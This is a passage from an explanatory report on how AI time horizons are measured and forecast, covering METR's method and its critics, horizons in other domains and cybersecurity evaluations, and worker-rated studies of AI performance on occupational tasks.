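The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to a straight line elsewhere. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less additional ability than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. GPT-4's 4-minute horizon is in the flat stretch, as are those of several other models from the same period. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, but their estimates for the strongest models almost match METR's.

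The flat stretch between 4 and 30 minutes matters most for trends that start in 2023. Horizons doubled about seven and a half times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, and nearly three of those doublings were in this stretch, where they required little extra ability. More recent growth was all above it. On the same task suite, horizons rose from 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later. They doubled about every 104 days, though a rate based on two models is only approximate.

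Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They found that their estimates of the models' abilities, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore measure models' overall ability on its software tasks better than it measures the exact length of task they can do. But the relationship between human time and difficulty could change again for tasks longer than a day. For example, if difficulty hardly rose between 30 and 100 hours, a small improvement in a model could triple its horizon, whereas a steep rise would make steady improvement look like a slowdown.

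METR's assumption about the curve has an odder effect on models that occasionally fail very easy tasks. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes and refitted the curve, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new scores were strictly better. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which pushes the two horizons apart.

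The 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because both come from a single curve determined by two numbers. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) acknowledged that a model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The similar growth of the two horizons is weaker evidence than it first appears that reliable performance has improved as quickly as performance at the 50% level.

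### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Growth that looks exponential can be the early part of an S-curve that later levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data supported this interpretation about as well. They took 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(a × date + b))),

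where h is the 50% horizon and γ is the ceiling. The turning point, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month, came out as June 6, 2025. Kwa and colleagues had fitted an S-curve to their own data and placed the turning point far in the future.

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. The best horizons in mid-2025 were about two hours, so this curve implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. METR measured Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, at 289 minutes (about 4.8 hours) on the original suite, which is above that ceiling. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6, since corrected to about 12 hours. Even the lower bound of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the implied ceiling.

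The early turning point came partly from how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR fits a line to the logarithms of the horizons. When errors are measured in minutes, a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-2, whose horizon is 2 seconds, as for GPT-5, so the few longest horizons almost completely determine the curve. The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential curve, but only the S-curve was fitted to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two fits were not directly comparable.

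Their main proposal was a formula that separates two sources of progress:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability).

Base ability comes from training on large amounts of data, and reasoning ability comes from further training in working through problems step by step. Each follows its own S-curve, with a fitted turning point of November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. On this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth, and reasoning took over as those gains faded. Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points can grow by large multiples until the last turning point, and then levels off.

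Measurements from later in 2026 count against those dates. An S-curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start and is half its initial value by the turning point, so gains from reasoning should have been fading well before June 2026. But in November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, about half the long-run figure. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the study's new, harder tasks.

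This does not rule out an eventual plateau. A further technique could have added another S-curve, but a formula that always allows one more S-curve can fit any period of growth, so it cannot predict when growth will end. Extending the exponential trend has a similar weakness, since it assumes that new techniques will keep arriving in time. Ge and colleagues considered continued exponential growth plausible and mainly wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are.

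Moss (2026) reached a similar conclusion with different methods in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Four reasonable trend shapes fitted the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts. The data are therefore much stronger evidence of rapid growth up to the latest measurement than of any particular future trend.

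### How realistic the tasks are

Witkin argued that METR's chart provides almost no information about whether AI can replace skilled workers. He cited differences that METR itself had listed between its tasks and real work. In METR's tasks, code scores the results automatically, no other people or AI agents are involved, and resources are rarely scarce. A single mistake seldom has serious consequences, and the environment usually stays the same unless the model changes it.

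METR had rated its tasks for this kind of messiness, and on the messier half no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thought this should have been METR's main result. But Kwa and colleagues had also found that models were improving at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. The two findings are compatible, because the first is about how well models performed in early 2025 and the second is about how fast they were improving. The low success rate is a good reason not to read a two-hour horizon as the ability to do any two-hour job, but it doesn't show that the doubling time is wrong.

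Automatic scoring also accepts work that people would reject. METR found that models' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. Their reasons included poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

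A rejection rate like that would have a large effect on horizons. If reviewers rejected half of the work that passes the tests, at every task length, only 25% of attempts at METR's 50% horizon would be acceptable. Reviewers would accept only half the work of even a model that passed every test, so it would have no meaningful 50% horizon for acceptable code. The task length at which 25% of attempts are acceptable would still double at METR's published rate. Growth would be slower than METR's figure if reviewers rejected a larger share of long tasks than of short ones, and faster if newer models wrote code that reviewers accepted more often.

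Records of work inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success.

Witkin was most critical of the human timings. METR had only about three successful attempts per HCAST task, and it recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional networks. Participants earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed, so most had a financial reason to work slowly. In METR's recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25–75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's maintainers had been 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors.

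His critics replied that such errors would affect all the horizons in the same way and leave the growth rate unchanged. Witkin disagreed, arguing that a specialist can save hours on a long task but only seconds on a very short one, so using specialists' times would reduce the time estimates for long tasks more and make the trend less steep.

Horizons grew 3,300-fold from GPT-2 to o3, released about six years later, which corresponds to a doubling every 193 days. In the worst case, the shortest task times are right and the longest are too long. If the longest are 5 times too long, the doubling time becomes about 240 days, and if they are 18 times too long, it becomes about 300 days. Even at 300 days, horizons would grow 2.3-fold a year, which is much slower than METR's estimate but still faster than doubling every year. Time spent reading instructions, by contrast, makes growth look slower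 than it is, because it inflates the times of short tasks by a larger proportion than those of long ones.

Other benchmarks offer some support for the trend. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on machine-learning tasks for models released between June 2023 and February 2026, close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023. But a language model estimated how long those tasks would take humans. In a comment on Transformer, Witkin argued that benchmarks of this kind share too many flaws to confirm one another, since many rely on guessed times and AI companies train their models heavily for them. The agreement is therefore better evidence that models have improved quickly at well-defined coding tasks than that METR's hours match the time ordinary programmers would need.

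### Earlier forecasts and later results

Models released after the original data was collected fit the faster recent growth rate better than the long-run one. o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. Doubling every 207 days, METR's long-run rate, would have raised the best horizon to about 5 hours by February 2026. Doubling every 118 days, the rate that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 and 2025, would have raised it to about 10 hours, much closer to the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6. The comparison is approximate because the task suite changed between the two measurements.

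Predictions of a sudden jump did not do well in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by that August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He estimated that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, down from 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically, so growth was faster but there was no very large jump.

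In January, Cotra had put her middle estimate for the end of 2026 at 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. When she reviewed the forecast in March, she worked out what different doubling times would have implied:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Predicted horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
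| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra concluded that her forecast would probably have been better if she had used only the previous year's growth. Besides the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she considered the model's results on long tasks. By her count, it had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in METR's suite at least once, including four in all six attempts. She now guessed that the horizon on similar tasks would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

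Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, which is close to Cotra's January estimate and far below her March one. But they used a different and harder set of tasks, so their result does not settle which forecast was better. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, and a year of growth at the 3.6-month rate would have taken that to about 54 hours. That is twice the reported figure, and the previous change of task suite moved one GPT-4 model's horizon by slightly more than a factor of two.

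Some forecasts of other kinds of AI progress were also too low. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, both AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) underestimated how quickly models would improve on several benchmarks, including one of competition mathematics. The superforecasters were further off. Careful forecasters can therefore underestimate progress, but benchmark scores cannot confirm a particular doubling time.

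Hours of one person's work may become a poor measure of AI ability as the trend extends to longer tasks. Cotra pointed out that a one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a project that takes one person a month can usually be split into parts. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Its time horizon could then rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. Cotra doubted that projects would divide so neatly, since breaking a six-month project into independent parts might take two months. Her colleague Tom Cunningham suggested measuring tasks by how long a large team would need. By that measure, counting the mentions of a horse in *Anna Karenina* would take one minute instead of about ten hours.

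## Time horizons outside software

METR's original doubling times came only from software or research tasks, so they are weak evidence about other fields. METR's July 2025 follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, estimated horizons for mathematics, science questions, computer use and self-driving.

### Estimating horizons from published scores

METR mostly reused existing results. It chose nine benchmarks that had public scores for many frontier models and some indication of how long people take to do the tasks. The benchmarks included MATH and a mock version of the AIME (mathematics contests), GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles). Two others, OSWorld and WebArena, tested computer use. In OSWorld a model works from screenshots of a desktop, and in WebArena it can use the underlying text of websites.

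The method extends the logistic curve from the original study to allow for guessing:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β(log2 h − log2 t))).

As before, h is the 50% horizon and t is the human time. The new term c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 1/4 for a question with four options and 1/1000 for the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Because the formula uses log2, each doubling in task length divides the odds of success by e^β, leaving guessing aside.

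The original study had results for every model on every task, which is enough to estimate both h and β. Many public leaderboards give only one overall percentage, which is not enough to estimate both. In those cases METR set β to 0.6, roughly the average on its own tasks, and searched for the h that reproduced the published score. If a benchmark reported separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions, METR could estimate both numbers.

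The assumed value of β has little effect on a model's estimated horizon when that horizon is close to the length of the tasks, but a large effect when it is much longer or shorter. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person two minutes and guessing never works. For a model that scores 40%, a β of 0.6 gives a horizon of 1.3 minutes and a β of 0.3 gives 0.8 minutes. For a model that scores 90%, the same two values give 25 minutes and more than five hours. When METR tried the shortcut on its own suite, the results were usually within 25% of the original horizons and always within a factor of two. The value of β came from that suite, whose tasks vary widely in length, so the error could easily be larger on other benchmarks.

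The human times were also much rougher than in the original study. For MATH, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he relied on his memory that easy, medium and hard problems had taken him about 8, 20 and 40 minutes when he practised for job interviews. For OSWorld, METR divided the lengths of demonstrations by 0.72 because people had completed only 72% of the tasks. Some leaderboards also lacked the best models or mixed results from different scaffolds. METR considered each benchmark's result noisy and put more trust in the overall pattern.

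METR had to calculate the time horizon for self-driving differently, using users' reports of how far Tesla's Full Self-Driving system travelled between disengagements, when the driver takes over or the system switches off. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, averaging one every k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance falls to one half at k × ln 2 minutes, so an average of 60 minutes between disengagements means a 50% horizon of 42 minutes.

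### Similar growth at very different levels

The table gives METR's results as of mid-2025. They are now out of date, because software horizons alone have grown since then from about two hours to more than a day.

| Field | 50% horizon | Doubling time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | 4 to 64 |
| Mock AIME alone | within the range above | about 3 months | 16 |
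| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar to the fields above | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | not comparable | about 20 months | 1.5 |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none | none |

Growth was at least roughly exponential wherever METR could fit a trend, and it did not clearly slow down in any field. This supports the view that rapid growth was not limited to METR's own tasks. But self-driving improved by only about 50% a year, which is slower than doubling. That figure describes one company's system, and METR thought the company's competitor Waymo was probably far ahead. Drivers may also have switched the system on only where they expected it to work.

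Time horizons on the language-model benchmarks differed far more in length than in growth rate. A model that could do 100-minute software tasks half the time had the same success rate on computer-use tasks of only one to two and a half minutes. OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures examined, but these do not obviously explain the equally short horizons on WebArena. The self-driving horizon is not comparable with the others, because an hour of driving is a long series of short decisions. Its horizon measures how rarely the system fails, while a one-hour programming task is harder than a one-minute task in ways besides length.

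Time horizons are a poor measure of ability on video questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but the figure would mean little because even a question about a long video often concerns only a few moments, and a person can skip to them. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25, which indicates that success depended only weakly on task length. Price was also a poor guide to difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the expensive jobs.

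### Converting a gap in level into a lag in time

If two fields have horizons that differ by a factor R and both double every d months, the weaker field trails by

lag = d × log2(R).

Suppose the horizon is 100 minutes in one field and 2 minutes in another, and both double every six months. The ratio is 50, and log2(50) is about 5.6, so the weaker field is 5.6 doublings, or 34 months, behind. After 34 months its horizon reaches 100 minutes, but the stronger field's has reached 5,000 minutes, or 83 hours. The ratio and the lag are unchanged, although the difference in minutes has grown 50-fold. METR put computer use about two years behind the stronger fields, which matches a 50-fold gap if horizons double every 4.3 months.

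When the doubling times differ, the ratio changes too. With a doubling time of a months in the stronger field and b months in the weaker one, the ratio after t months is

R(t) = R(0) × 2^(t/a − t/b).

The next table keeps the stronger field at six months and varies the weaker one.

| Doubling time in the weaker field | Ratio after two years | Time for the weaker field to reach 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
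| 4 months | 12.5 | 23 months |
| 6 months | 50 | 34 months |
| 12 months | 200 | 68 months |
| 20 months | 348 | 113 months |

At four months per doubling, the weaker field would catch up after 68 months. At 12 months, the rate in the popular claim, it would still fall further behind. The stronger field passed the two-minute mark 34 months ago in every row, but that lag predicts when the weaker field will reach the stronger field's current level only if both grow at the same rate. In METR's data, computer use was the only field with both a very short horizon and a language-model trend, so METR could not tell whether such fields tend to catch up or stagnate.

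### Computer use and mathematics since 2025

Researchers can no longer answer that question with the original OSWorld benchmark. Epoch AI's analysis, *OSWorld*, found that its tasks typically take people only a few minutes, many don't need a graphical interface, and the tasks change over time. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on an updated version of the benchmark.

XLANG Lab and collaborators responded with *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 longer jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the model files an expense claim using receipts from an email account, bank records and an earlier report, and has to notice a new email that arrives while it is working and changes the claim. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the jobs, and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, completed 18.2%.

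METR's shortcut converts Opus 4.7's score to a horizon of about 17 minutes, if every job is treated as 1.6 hours long and β is 0.6. That would be roughly ten times the level of early 2025. But the results by task length do not fit the curve, which predicts about 38% success on half-hour jobs and 11% on 200-minute jobs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of jobs shorter than 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any job longer than 163 minutes. A model has no 50% horizon if its success rate stays below 50% even on short jobs.

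Only 11% of the jobs that take people less than half an hour were easy for the models. These short jobs were hard for reasons unrelated to length. For example, a person easily closes a pop-up window that drifts across the screen, but a model that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be. *OSWORLD 2.0* concluded that time-horizon trends from software "transfer only partially" to general computer use.

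Scores have risen since June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 72.6%, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures include partial credit for unfinished jobs. By that measure, Opus 4.8 had already scored 54.8% in June. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 as fully completing 41.7% of jobs. This is about twice the June record, but Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run, which may explain some of the increase. Computer use has clearly kept improving, but these scores do not establish a doubling time.

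In mathematics, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. A score that close to the maximum gives only a lower limit for the model's time horizon. OpenAI also reported that the model had helped solve long-standing open problems, but such problems cannot extend the scale because no person had solved them, so there is no human completion time to compare against.

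### Cybersecurity measured by other evaluators

AISI has tested models on its own software tasks as well as on cybersecurity tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025, so the odds of success grew at least 12-fold. With METR's slope (β) of 0.6, that is a little over four doublings of the horizon in about 20 months, or about one every five months. The slope comes from a different set of tasks, but the result is close to METR's own figures for the period.

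AISI has published doubling times only for cybersecurity. Its February 2026 estimate used an 80% success rate, so the horizons are shorter than METR's headline figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Lyptus Research, a separate group, applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity with the help of ten professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

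| Field and evaluator | Models covered | Doubling time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, AISI | early 2023 to mid-2025 | 8 months | 2.8 |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 |
| Cybersecurity, Lyptus Research | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 |
| Cybersecurity, Lyptus Research | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 |
| Software, AISI's calculation from METR's data | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 |

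Every rate in the table is faster than one doubling a year, and both cybersecurity evaluators found faster growth in the recent period. AISI's recent estimate does not depend on any single model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. But METR's own suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, so the agreement with METR's results is little evidence about less similar work.

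Lyptus estimated a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly a quarter of METR's 12-hour estimate for the same model on software. At 5.7 months per doubling, that is a lag of about 11 months. Different limits on the model's working budget could explain part of the gap.

AISI's tasks have since become too easy to measure the newest models' time horizons. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at all six on every attempt, even though AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

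AISI has therefore turned to harder simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that both models solved the hardest network in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI described a rapid advance since April, but a jump from no successes to complete success on one test is not enough to calculate a doubling time.

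### The range of horizons and the work without one

METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, which would put some fields years behind others. A 1,000-fold difference (three orders of magnitude) is about ten doublings, or a lag of five years if every field's horizon doubles every six months.

Examples from 2025 already covered a similar range. *Where's my ten minute AGI* pointed out that the best systems completed little more than 40% of OSWorld tasks, which took people a median of 112 seconds, yet could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. METR cited a suggestion that chess engines, which are specialised programs, have even longer horizons, of years, because a person might not match their play even with years of thought. Computers surpassed the best human players at chess in 1997 but at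 Go only in 2016, almost two decades later.

Much paid work has no time-horizon estimate. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and METR noted that its benchmarks leave out most of their key skills. For physical work, METR had only the driving data and RLBench, a set of robot tasks that it timed by the length of demonstrations. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cautioned that fields differ in their inputs, outputs and ways of verifying results, and do not form a single progression of difficulty. A horizon from one field is therefore a poor guide to another's. Ratings by workers cover many more office tasks, but they measure whether a result is acceptable, not how long people take on a common set of tasks.

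Unmeasured fields may also differ systematically from measured ones. Benchmark tasks are usually easy to run and score, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning, and researchers may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR acknowledged that either tendency could make AI seem more capable, or seem to be improving faster, than it is in unmeasured fields.

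## Paid work judged by people who do it

Most office work can't be scored automatically, because someone has to decide whether a letter, a plan or an analysis is good enough to use. The research group MIT FutureTech therefore asked workers to rate AI answers to tasks from occupations they had experience in. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 of these ratings, covering over 6,000 tasks.

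### How workers rated the answers

The tasks come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the typical tasks of each occupation. The researchers asked GPT-4 to pick tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the working time, and it picked 11,768 of 18,786. This removed tasks that are mainly physical but kept those that only partly involve text. GPT-5 then turned each task into realistic assignments of about 150 words, which had to contain all the information needed to complete them.

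The published results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 assignments. Five models, drawn from 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each assignment in no more than 700 words. The raters lived in the United States and had worked in the relevant occupation for at least six months. They first confirmed that the assignment was realistic and typical of the task, then rated the five answers without knowing that AI had written them. Their median estimate of how long an assignment would take a person was 2.75 hours. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible times and other signs of careless work.

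Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A score of 1 to 3 means someone would have to redo much or all of the work, and 4 to 6 means the answer helps but needs editing. A 7 meets the minimum requirements without changes, an 8 matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 is better than that. Mertens and colleagues counted 7 or more as a success. Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Each rater saw five answers, all from models, so an 8 reflects the rater's own idea of average work rather than a comparison with a colleague's answer.

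### Steep and flat success curves

The study's title refers to two ways in which AI could spread through work. In a "crashing wave", success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so a model completes almost every task below a certain length and almost none above it. Each improvement raises that length, so people whose tasks are just above it would see AI go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding within a short time. In a "rising tide", success changes little with task length, so a model succeeds at some tasks of every length, and each improvement raises success a little across all of them.

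To find out which description fits, the researchers used a logistic curve, as METR does:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log10 T.

Here p is the chance that an answer scores at least 7, T is the human time in minutes, and α sets the overall level. The slope β is the change in the logarithm of the odds when a task takes ten times as long. For all models together, α was 1.02 and β was −0.27. This curve predicts success on 70% of five-minute tasks and 57% of eight-hour tasks. On METR's tasks, GPT-5's predicted success falls from 94% to 26% over the same range.

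Newer models had almost exactly the same slope as older ones but a higher level, so they were better at short and long tasks alike. Mertens and colleagues concluded that AI was progressing as a rising tide. By contrast, models with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, did clearly better than smaller ones on short tasks but only slightly better on long ones.

Their slope is much flatter than the −1.08 they calculated from METR's data, and they examined several possible reasons. METR's suite includes tasks that take a person only seconds, but removing the shortest tasks changed METR's slope only to −0.99. Fitting each of the 41 models separately did not generally make the curves steeper. Errors in the raters' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Errors that large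 are unlikely, since METR found that about 80% of its staff's estimates were within a factor of four. The researchers thought a more important reason was that METR's software tasks usually have a definite right result, while ordinary work requires a wider mix of knowledge and allows many acceptable answers.

The type of occupation cannot fully explain this, however, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was −0.29, almost the same as for work in general. The format of the assignments may matter more. Real projects often take a long time because people have to find information, consult others and correct earlier mistakes. A 150-word assignment that supplies all the facts removes much of that work, so a 20-hour task may be only slightly harder than a two-hour one.

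Inconsistent ratings could also flatten the curve. Suppose raters wrongly accept a fifth of bad answers and wrongly reject a fifth of good ones. A true fall in success from 90% to 10% would then look like a fall from 74% to 26%. The study had about one rating per answer, so it could not average out differences between raters. Mertens and colleagues acknowledged that the ratings might be noisy but doubted that this biased their estimates much.

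### Differences between occupations

Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The table shows some of the 22 occupational groups.

| Occupational group | Success rate | Average human time | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | 920 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | 5,235 |
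| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | 5,680 |
| Teaching and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 hours | 6,050 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | 6,510 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | 5,755 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 600 |

The high figure for repair work covers only the parts that a written answer could help with, such as explaining a fault or planning an inspection, so it does not mean that a language model can do most of a mechanic's job. The figure for legal work is less certain than most because it comes from only about 120 assignments.

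The highest and lowest groups differ by a modest 19 percentage points, but the gap looks enormous when converted to task length. At the overall slope of −0.27, a task would have to be about 1,000 times as long to lower success from 69.0% to 49.8%. When success depends so little on length, two fields can have fairly similar success rates even if their time horizons differ by several orders of magnitude.

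### One improvement, two very different rates

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, frontier models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Mertens and colleagues expressed this progress in two ways. The length of task models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while the failure rate was on course to halve only every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length.

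Both figures come from one equation, which adds the model's release date R, in years, to the earlier curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + δR + β log10 T.

The number δ is the yearly gain in the logarithm of the odds. For success to stay the same while R increases by a year, log10 T has to rise by δ divided by the size of the slope. A doubling of T adds 0.301 to log10 T, so

doubling time in years = 0.301 × |β| / δ.

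A doubling time of 2.7 months means that task length grows by a factor of 2^(12/2.7), or about 22, each year. The base-10 logarithm of 22 is 1.34, and multiplying it by the slope of 0.27 gives a yearly gain δ of about 0.36. The odds of success therefore grow by a factor of e^0.36, or about 1.44, each year. At that rate, a 60% success rate (odds of 1.5 to 1) rises to about 68% (odds of 2.15 to 1) after a year. The same improvement can thus be described as a 22-fold increase in task length or as a rise of eight percentage points, from 60%, on tasks of a fixed length.

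Over that year, the failure rate falls from 40% to 32%. Cutting it from 40% to 20% takes about 2.7 years, since the odds of success have to rise from 1.5 to 1 to 4 to 1, and ln(4/1.5)/0.36 is about 2.7. In that time, the task length at a fixed success rate doubles 12 times, growing more than 4,000-fold.

The doubling time is short mainly because the curve is flat. In the next table, the yearly improvement is still from 60% to 68%, and only the slope changes.

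| Slope per tenfold increase in task length | Yearly growth in task length | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | about 4,100-fold | 1 month |
| −0.27, from the workers' ratings | 22-fold | 2.7 months |
| −1.08, calculated from METR's data | 2.2-fold | 10.8 months |

If the curve were completely flat, even a tiny improvement would make the doubling time zero. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues preferred to measure progress by the change in success rates, though they also placed their 2.7-month doubling time at the fast end of existing estimates. That comparison is misleading about how much models improved on any particular task. METR's doubling time for 2024 and 2025 was 118 days, or nearly four months. Because METR's curve is steeper, that slower doubling still raises success from 60% to about 80% in a year, a larger gain than the rise to 68% in the workers' ratings.

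The length of tasks AI can complete also depends heavily on the required success rate. At 60% success, task length started at 1.5 hours in mid-2024 and, doubling every 2.7 months, would have reached about 70 hours after 15 months. At 80% success, it never exceeded about five minutes during the study.

The two measures even disagree about which level of quality improved fastest:

| Required score | Doubling time of task length | Halving time of failures |
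|---|---|---|
| 7, minimally sufficient | 2.7 months | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| 8, average worker | 2.4 months | 2.3 to 3.1 years |
| 9, better than average | 1.6 months | 3.2 to 4.5 years |

Progress on the best work was fastest when measured by task length but slowest when measured by failures. The curve of success against task length is flatter for a score of 9, which shortens the doubling time. But only 27% of answers reached that score, and halving a failure rate of 73% requires the odds of success to grow 4.7-fold, compared with 2.7-fold for a failure rate of 40%. Whether these rates amount to "doubling" depends on the scale used to measure capability.

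If the trend continued, success at the minimum standard would reach 88–97% by 2030, depending on task length. The researchers regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. The forecast also assumes that raters would recognise near-perfect work. If they wrongly rejected a fifth of good answers, measured success could not exceed 80%.

These success rates do not show what share of jobs AI could do. GPT-4 had already removed tasks that it rated as unlikely to benefit much from AI. Models did not have to open files, use software or talk with a client over several days, and no employer used the answers. A worker who reads a plan can miss a mistake that would become obvious when someone tried to carry out the plan. Adoption also depends on costs and regulations, which the study did not measure.

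### AI compared with a professional's version

In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, introduced in 2025, experts compare a model's work with a professional's version of the same task. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues based the tasks on the work of people with an average of 14 years' experience. They chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output.

In the original results, the best models were approaching the professionals in quality. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, models beat the professionals shortly after the benchmark's release. AI therefore passed the human standard on this test much sooner than the workers' ratings would suggest it will reach near-perfect success. The two results are compatible because a model needs to win only half of its comparisons to match the professionals, and it can do that while still producing much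 unusable work.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance improved roughly linearly. The odds of winning a comparison could still have grown exponentially, because odds that double at a steady pace produce win rates that rise in a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%.

High scores also would not show that AI could take over the 44 occupations. Epoch AI reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) and concluded that models that improve on them should also become more useful in practice. But the benchmarks' tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, while in most jobs people also have to work out what needs doing and where to find the information.

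### Whole freelance projects

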